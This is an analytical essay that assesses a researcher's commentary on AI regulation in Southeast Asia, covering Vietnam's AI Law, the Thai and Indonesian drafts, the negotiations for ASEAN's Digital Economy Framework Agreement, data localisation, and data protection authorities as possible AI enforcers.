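Ex-post law acts only after harm is done, so a woman whose face appears in a deepfake needs police who can find its maker, a court that will hear her case, and a way to enforce the ruling. Fong therefore doubted that such law would work yet in ASEAN's less developed members.

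Fong groups Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam together because they were then ASEAN's newest members, but Vietnam's rule-of-law score is closer to the upper-middle-income average than to Laos's. The comparison leaves out the Philippines because it belongs to none of the groups.

Fong doesn't discuss the problem that the figures also pose for preventive law. A country with weak regulators will struggle both to inspect an AI system before its release and to punish the company afterwards. The figures therefore support her view that a binding regional law would be hard to enforce, but they don't show that prevention is more practical than remedies. Vietnam, in the bottom 40% of countries for regulatory quality, has since become the first country in Southeast Asia to pass a law on AI.

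### Vietnam's AI Law

Vietnam adopted its AI Law in December 2025, to take effect in phases over four years from March 2026. At the same time, it updated its intellectual property and cybersecurity laws with new provisions on AI. In her February 2026 article on Fulcrum, Fong noted that the government still had to appoint the regulators and work out enforcement details.

Vietnam's law, like the EU AI Act, sorts AI systems by risk. Fong finds two main differences. The EU classifies banned systems as "unacceptable" risks, while Vietnam classifies only lawful systems and therefore has fewer categories. The EU also looks at what a system is used for, whereas Vietnam looks at the impact it could have.

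The first difference may matter less than it seems, because a banned system is illegal whether or not it has its own category. The Tech for Good Institute counts four tiers in the Vietnamese law, perhaps because it includes unlawful systems. The second difference could matter more to companies. The EU lists credit scoring for individuals as a high-risk use, so a bank can look up its obligations. Classifying systems by impact leaves more to judgement, and two banks with similar loan models might need to work out how many people each model affects and how badly. But it can cover a harmful use that nobody thought to list.

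The OECD describes Vietnam's AI law as inspired by the EU's but more concerned with national sovereignty, control of data and domestic infrastructure. The law provides for a national fund to develop AI and a sandbox for testing products. Foreign suppliers of high-risk systems must have a local contact point, and some must meet further requirements, such as opening a business in Vietnam. Companies have had little time to adjust, since the law replaced most of the AI provisions in a law Vietnam had passed earlier in 2025.

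### The Thai and Indonesian drafts

Thailand began drafting an AI law in 2023 and then made little progress for two years. The agency in charge later explained that it had started with the EU AI Act and needed to adapt it to local conditions. Under the current draft, each sector's regulator would decide which uses are high-risk. Thailand held a public consultation in 2025, and in February 2026 Fong found that the agency was still revising the draft, with no clear date for passing it.

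Indonesia was also taking a sectoral approach, which included finance, education and healthcare. Fong described its planned framework as soft law and expected the president to sign it as regulations in early 2026.

The argument for this approach is that a health regulator understands medical software better than a general AI authority would. But many AI systems are used in several sectors. One chatbot can help a student with homework, suggest a diagnosis and explain a loan, so three regulators could reach different conclusions about it, or each could leave it to the others. Thailand's draft includes an AI governance centre, which could help if it has the power to settle such cases.

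### What has changed since 2023

The number of national AI strategies has barely changed. Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act* still counts six, now out of eleven ASEAN members, with Cambodia and Laos drafting theirs. What countries have done beyond writing a strategy has changed more.

| Country | August 2023 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI strategy | Binding AI Law, phased in from March 2026 |
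| Malaysia | AI strategy | Voluntary guidelines; AI Governance Bill in drafting, July 2026 |
| Thailand | Draft AI strategy | Voluntary guidelines; draft law under revision, February 2026 |
| Indonesia | AI strategy | New roadmap in 2025; presidential regulations planned for early 2026 |
| Philippines | AI strategy | New strategy in 2025 and a national governance framework; several bills proposed |
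| Singapore | AI strategy | Voluntary frameworks and an AI safety institute |
| Brunei | No AI strategy | Voluntary AI guide; data protection order of 2025 |
| Cambodia | No AI strategy | Consultation on a draft strategy, June 2025; no data protection law |
| Laos | No AI strategy | Strategy in drafting; data law covers electronic data only |
| Myanmar | No AI strategy | Strategy planned; cybersecurity law of 2025; no data protection law |
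| Timor-Leste | Not yet a member | No AI strategy or data protection law |

Malaysia has moved furthest since Fong's latest survey. In February 2026, she listed it with Brunei and Singapore, whose AI frameworks are voluntary. By July, the Tech for Good Institute reported that the Malaysian government was drafting a bill to cover the whole life of an AI system, as a "preventive layer" on top of existing laws. In most of the region's larger markets, companies still had only older privacy and security laws to follow.

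Fong considers the missing data protection laws in Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste more pressing than the missing AI strategies. This seems right, because a strategy mostly describes what a government hopes to do, while a data protection law can give people rights against a company that misuses their information. Timor-Leste also has more basic problems, since only 34% of its people used the internet in 2023 and its digital plan, which runs to 2032, doesn't mention AI.

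ASEAN has since produced something closer to the timetable Fong asked for in 2023. According to the OECD, its Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030 describes three levels of policy maturity, with actions suited to each. But each government assesses its own level, so the roadmap puts less pressure on slow governments than outside monitoring would.

### Do countries copy foreign rules?

Fong thinks Southeast Asian governments choose parts of foreign rules and adapt them to their own priorities and institutions. She finds the EU's risk-based approach the most widely adapted, with some influence from South Korea and Japan, which she describes as putting innovation first. Fong also pointed out in 2023 that companies that do business with Europe may have to follow EU rules directly, wherever they are based, as already happens with data protection.

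The examples of Vietnam and Thailand support Fong's reading. Thailand's two lost years also suggest that starting from a foreign law doesn't save much time. But the models overlap more than her labels imply. South Korea's AI law classifies systems by risk and allows heavy fines, and Iida and colleagues compare it to the EU's.

Adaptation can also make rules less compatible, as Vietnam's extra requirements for foreign suppliers do.

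### Chinese models and American pressure

China has had much less influence on the region's rules than on its technology. In her Fulcrum article, Fong says that Chinese principles for AI governance have gained little traction, perhaps because China's approach differs from the region's or because governments don't want to take sides. But Chinese language models are cheap and open, so companies can adapt them. She says their share of global use rose from 13% to about 30% during 2025, and that this could eventually increase interest in Chinese rules. She gives no figure for Southeast Asia, and using a Chinese model doesn't require a government to adopt Chinese law. Laos may be a better example of the influence she has in mind, since it is working with China on its first large-scale AI system while drafting its strategy.

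Malaysia is Fong's example of a country under pressure from both China and the United States. In May 2025, she reports, it announced that its national AI system used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In October it signed a trade agreement with the United States that discourages preferential economic cooperation with any country that "jeopardises essential US interests". If Malaysia went ahead with such cooperation, Fong writes, American tariffs on its goods could return to 24%.

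The clause may not apply to DeepSeek, because a company can use an open model without any preferential deal between governments. A joint project with Chinese state support would be riskier. The threat could still discourage Malaysia from choosing Chinese technology, since the tariff would hit exporters that have nothing to do with AI.

John Lee, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that China has the better plan for winning AI business in Southeast Asia's developing economies, even if the United States stays ahead in the technology. But American companies are also active in the region. Microsoft and a government office lead a programme that Singapore launched in August 2026 to help companies adopt AI agents, according to Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and AI Adoption* (2026).

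## What does Fong expect from the regional digital agreement and from data protection bodies?

Fong expects DEFA to help keep members' AI rules from diverging too much. She also thinks data protection authorities could enforce AI rules, at least in the countries with the most experience. She wrote four commentaries on DEFA between November 2023 and June 2025, while governments were negotiating it. She was right that the talks would overrun, and her ideas on data transfers seem close to what ASEAN agreed. Her hopes for AI are harder to check, because officials have described the plans for payments and trade documents in much more detail than the AI provisions.

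### Why a trade agreement matters for AI

Many AI services send data across borders. For example, a Thai bank might rent a fraud-detection system that runs on servers in Singapore and send the customer's account details there each time it checks a payment. If Thai law required banks to keep this data in Thailand, a rule known as data localisation, the bank would have to find a supplier with servers in Thailand or build its own system. Such rules can also prevent a developer from combining hospital scans from several countries to train one model, which is a particular problem for small countries with little data of their own.

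A start-up that sells the same AI tool in six countries may have to comply with six sets of data rules. Harmonised rules could lower the cost of compliance and make data transfers more predictable, as Ranosa-Joshi (2026) notes in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*. Both changes would help the small firms Fong worries about.

DEFA also covers AI directly. *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, lists AI among the agreement's emerging areas, along with financial technology and source code protection. In other trade agreements, source code clauses usually stop governments from demanding a program's code before allowing the program on the market. Depending on the exceptions, such a clause could make it harder for a regulator to examine an AI system it suspects of bias. Fong doesn't discuss this in her articles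 on DEFA.

### A slow negotiation

ASEAN launched the DEFA negotiations in September 2023 and wanted to finish them within two years. Two months later, Fong wrote that 24 months "could be a tall order". She compared DEFA with Singapore's bilateral digital agreements with Australia, which took 5 months, and South Korea, which took 18. DEFA had ten parties, and a study for ASEAN had recommended that it cover nine subjects.

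Fong's two examples are both bilateral deals, and one took more than three times as long as the other, so they can't be used to estimate how much longer ten governments need. Her list of what slows such talks is more useful. It includes differences between existing laws, the number of provisions, "red lines" such as data localisation, and the choice between fully harmonised standards and looser minimum requirements. She was still fairly optimistic, partly because ASEAN had started talks two years earlier than its own roadmap required.

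By May 2025, Singapore's trade ministry, MTI (2025), said the aim was "substantial conclusion" by the end of the year, which generally means settling the main points and leaving some articles open. ASEAN reached that stage in October. A month later, officials met in Jakarta for a fifteenth round of talks on the pending articles, according to Timor-Leste's Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *ASEAN 15th Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) Negotiating Committee Meeting* (2025). ASEAN (2026) announced that they resolved the last issues in Manila on 27–29 May 2026, three weeks after ministers had told them to. The negotiations took almost 33 months.

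The Philippine president handed the agreement to ASEAN's secretary-general the day after ministers signed it in November (Nuval, 2026, *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*).

Fong and ASEAN both cite a projection that DEFA could double the region's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030. This now looks very unlikely. The projection assumes that the digital economy would reach about $1 trillion by 2030 without the agreement, but Cepeda cites a newer report by Google, Temasek and Bain that puts it at $368 billion in 2026 and expects it to pass $1 trillion by 2035. It would have to grow by more than 50% a year to get from $368 billion to $2 trillion in four years, and DEFA won't take effect until mid-2027. The two studies may define the digital economy differently, though. Fong also cautioned in 2025 that easier online payments won't help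 much if slow customs and poor logistics hold up parcels.

### Data localisation and trusted transfers

*Digging Deeper with DEFA*, which Fong wrote shortly before the first round of talks in December 2023, examines how much the members differed in digital readiness. It uses the ASEAN Digital Integration Index (ADII), which scores each country on six areas: trade and logistics, data protection and cybersecurity, payments and identities, skills, innovation, and institutions and infrastructure. The gap between the best and worst members was widest in data protection and cybersecurity, at over 70 points. Malaysia scored highest there, ahead of the richer Singapore and Brunei. The region as a whole did worst on skills.

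These scores are from 2021, and several countries have passed data protection laws since. The gap has probably not closed, though, because some of the least prepared members still have no such law.

Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam all have some form of data localisation, and a government that wants to control its citizens' data may keep such rules however well its neighbours protect data. Fong therefore thought some obstacles would need a change in "government mindsets" as well as training. A dispute over whether to ban localisation had just halted digital trade talks in the US-led Indo-Pacific Economic Framework.

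Fong suggested a "whitelist" for cases where governments could not agree on identical rules. Countries on the list would agree on some underlying standards and trust each other to protect data sent between them. For example, a Malaysian hospital could send scans to an AI company in Singapore without checking whether Singapore's law matched Malaysia's in every detail. Fong took the idea from the EU's digital partnerships, which rely on a common understanding instead of binding, identical standards. She also suggested turning Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, which researches technology for handling data securely, into a regional project.

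A whitelist mainly helps countries that already have decent safeguards. Cambodia, for example, could hardly join one without a data protection law. Fong therefore proposes a capacity-building plan with targets, deadlines and funding. Ideally, someone would also monitor the results, although she accepts that this would cost ASEAN more. She thinks bilateral projects could serve as pilots. Singapore and Malaysia, for instance, had already agreed to cooperate on data protection and cybersecurity.

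The final agreement may come close to her whitelist. In June 2026, before the text was public, the British technology trade association techUK expected DEFA to include mutual recognition of national data protection systems and to ban only "unnecessary" data localisation (*ASEAN Concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*). The model for mutual recognition is the EU's adequacy system, in which the European Commission decides whether another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely.

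The word "unnecessary" could leave governments a lot of freedom. Vietnam, for example, could say its localisation rules are necessary for national security. The European business lobby EU-ABC (2025) had wanted the agreement to stop members from using localisation as a cybersecurity tool. If techUK is right about the wording, governments may still be able to do this if they can defend the rule as necessary.

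### When a restriction is a safeguard

Fong, in *The DEFA Treads a Fine Line to be Successful* (2024), argued that ASEAN shouldn't try to remove every restriction on digital trade. She used an OECD index that gives higher scores to countries with more restrictive rules. Laos (0.499), Cambodia (0.405) and Indonesia (0.307) had the highest scores in the region, mostly because of limits on data transfers and other problems with infrastructure and connectivity.

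However, the index also counts some laws that protect confidential information as restrictions. For example, a rule that stops a clinic from pasting patients' records into a foreign chatbot may inconvenience the chatbot's supplier, but it protects the patients. Countries also score worse if their courts can't issue quick temporary orders against intellectual property infringement. Removing rules would worsen this problem, which is too little enforcement. Fong concluded that opening up completely could do more harm than good where safeguards and enforcement are weak.

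Fong also cited Singapore as evidence. It had 72.1% of ASEAN's digital services exports in 2022, followed by the Philippines with 11.5%. Singapore's restrictiveness score was moderate, and countries with lower scores traded much less. Fong took this to mean that digital trade needs a balance between openness and security.

Singapore's success shows that a country can export a lot without having the region's fewest restrictions, but not that the restrictions helped. Professional services such as consulting and accounting make up over half of the average ASEAN member's digital services exports, and Singapore is a regional base for multinational companies. Fong names other advantages, including education, contract enforcement and fast internet. Any of these could explain its lead even if its restrictions reduced trade a little. A better test would follow one country before and after it changed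 a rule, or compare countries with similar skills and infrastructure.

Her main argument depends only on the index counting some useful protections as barriers, not on Singapore. Negotiators therefore have to judge each restriction separately, which takes longer than agreeing to lower a score.

### Two tiers of members

By mid-2025, people involved in the talks expected ASEAN to put DEFA into effect in stages. Fong supported this in Fulcrum's *Two-Tiered DEFA Needs A Coherent Strategy For Implementation*. The more digitally developed members would form Tier 1, and the rest would form Tier 2 and have more time to meet the agreement's terms. ASEAN had done something similar with trade in goods, giving Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam several more years than the older members to remove tariffs.

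The alternative was "ASEAN minus X", which lets willing members go ahead while others stay out until they are ready. Fong thought this could widen the digital gap, because less prepared countries might not join at the same time as the rest. The two approaches differ partly in their deadlines, since a Tier 2 government has already accepted the rules and knows when it must comply, whereas one that stays out can put off the decision indefinitely.

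A two-tier agreement has a milder version of the same problem, since the leading countries still benefit first. Fong had raised this objection to staggered timetables in 2023. She therefore wanted continuous capacity-building at the core of the agreement, so that Tier 2 countries would use the extra time to catch up.

ASEAN would also have to decide which countries belong in each tier. Singapore and Malaysia had high total ADII scores, while Laos and Myanmar had the lowest. Fong suggested that Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar could form Tier 2 because their totals lagged behind the others. But the total weights all six aspects equally. She thought institutions and infrastructure should count for more, and she wanted to include digital literacy, which the index leaves out.

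The weights can change the result. Suppose ASEAN scored two imaginary countries on just two aspects, and required an average of 55 for Tier 1:

| | Infrastructure score | Data protection score | Average, equal weights | Average, infrastructure counted twice | Average, data protection counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 67 | 53 |
| Country B | 45 | 70 | 58 | 53 | 62 |

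With equal weights, both countries are in Tier 1. If infrastructure counts twice, Country B drops to Tier 2, and if data protection counts twice, Country A does. Governments would have reason to argue for the weights that suited them, and under ASEAN's consensus rule any of them could delay the decision. Fong recognised that members would disagree and asked for a consensus on the method, but didn't propose specific weights.

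Putting each country in a single tier is also rather crude. Thailand had the region's highest score for digital trade and logistics but did less well in other areas. It might be ready for electronic trade documents before it is ready for freer data transfers.

ASEAN seems to have chosen a more flexible arrangement. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the pact reflects members' differing levels of readiness, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026). For example, he said, countries ready to allow data flows in a particular sector could start together, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security, and others could join later.

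This is close to ASEAN minus X for individual projects, even though the members share one agreement. It avoids a dispute over index weights, and Thailand could join each project when it was ready. But a country that isn't ready may have no deadline for joining, which is the problem Fong wanted to avoid. The agreement could still give less prepared members longer to comply with its general rules, which would preserve part of her two-tier idea.

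Timor-Leste is in a weaker position than a Tier 2 country would be. Fong had warned that slow and expensive internet was holding back its businesses. In January 2026, Gan told Singapore's parliament in *Written reply to PQ on Bilateral Economic Engagement Strategies* that the new member still had to accede to all of ASEAN's treaties, which would take time. Its representatives took part in the DEFA signing, but it had yet to formally accede, according to Radar Digital's *ASEAN signs DEFA agreement for digital trade and payments* (2026).

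### How much does DEFA require on AI?

DEFA is legally binding, but binding treaties often contain clauses that require very little. If governments promise to allow certain data transfers, a company can cite a blocked transfer as a violation. If they only promise to cooperate on AI, it is hard to say what would count as one.

In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, expected DEFA to require shared facilities for testing AI and common safeguards for "high-impact" models. ERIA, a regional research institute, also wanted AI-related commitments in the agreement, according to its *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*. Writing on Fulcrum in February 2026, Fong expected something more modest: a chapter on emerging issues, including AI, that would help to align operational standards and best practices.

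Officials' later statements support Fong's view more than the ITU's. ASEAN's statement on the end of the talks mentions AI once, as an example of an emerging technology, and doesn't mention test facilities or safeguards for models. Nuval lists emerging technologies among the areas of cooperation, with AI as a way to promote innovation. The AI provisions are therefore probably promises to cooperate, though only the agreement's wording can show whether this is right.

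DEFA reportedly embeds the ASEAN AI Guide's seven principles, though ASEAN's statement doesn't confirm this. If it does, governments would have accepted the principles in a treaty for the first time, but a bank would still need more than a general commitment to fairness to know how to test its loan model.

Cooperation may do little to reduce the fragmentation that concerns Fong. For example, it would not force Vietnam to drop its extra requirements for foreign suppliers of high-risk AI. The agreement's rules on data could therefore affect AI companies more than its chapter on AI.

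### Data protection authorities as AI enforcers

If members recognise each other's data protection systems, they will need officials who can judge whether a neighbour's safeguards work. Fong thinks these officials might enforce AI rules as well. On Fulcrum in 2026, she discussed a proposal to make data protection authorities the central bodies that coordinate and enforce AI policy.

The idea is most advanced in the EU. Under the AI Act, each member state must appoint market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems comply with the law. The European Data Protection Board has encouraged governments to give this job to their data protection authorities. G7 privacy officials agree, because these authorities have already written guidelines, assessed how AI affects people and acted against breaches.

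These endorsements are weaker than they look because both groups are recommending a larger role for their own institutions. The Board consists mainly of the heads of data protection authorities, and the G7 officials also work in privacy regulation. The AI Act gives oversight to a wider range of authorities. Governments can choose which authority to appoint for most uses, and financial supervisors normally oversee AI that banks use in their financial services.

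There is still a good case for the proposal. Data protection authorities often have investigators and legal powers, and many AI harms involve personal data. If a bank used a model to refuse someone a home loan, the authority could check whether the bank had a legal basis for using the applicant's data and whether the data was accurate. The authority would need different skills to test statistically whether the model's decisions were unfair to some ethnic groups. Some AI systems, such as those that control factory robots, may use no personal data.

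Fong recognises this problem and says the authorities would need the skills to monitor the whole AI supply chain, from development to use, as well as the data that goes in. They would also need a reliable way to work with other regulators, such as those for competition and consumer protection.

Fong gives two Asian examples of data protection authorities working on AI. South Korea's commission published guidelines on generative AI in August 2025. Singapore's commission worked with IMDA on the country's AI governance frameworks and on AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems. Both examples show that these authorities can write good guidance, but writing guidance is different from inspecting or fining a company that doesn't want to cooperate.

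Fong thinks Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are best placed to adopt this model, because they have more established AI industries and their regulators already have ways to coordinate. Elsewhere, governments may first need to hire and train staff and invest in their existing authorities. Countries with no data protection law would have to start by passing one.

Of the three countries, Singapore is the easiest case to accept. Thailand's draft AI law gives sector regulators a large role, so the data protection authority might coordinate them rather than enforce the rules alone. Vietnam needed an enforcer most urgently, because of its new AI Law, but Fong doesn't say whether the model would suit it. She also doesn't compare the authorities' staff, budgets or enforcement records, which would be the most direct evidence of whether they could regulate AI.
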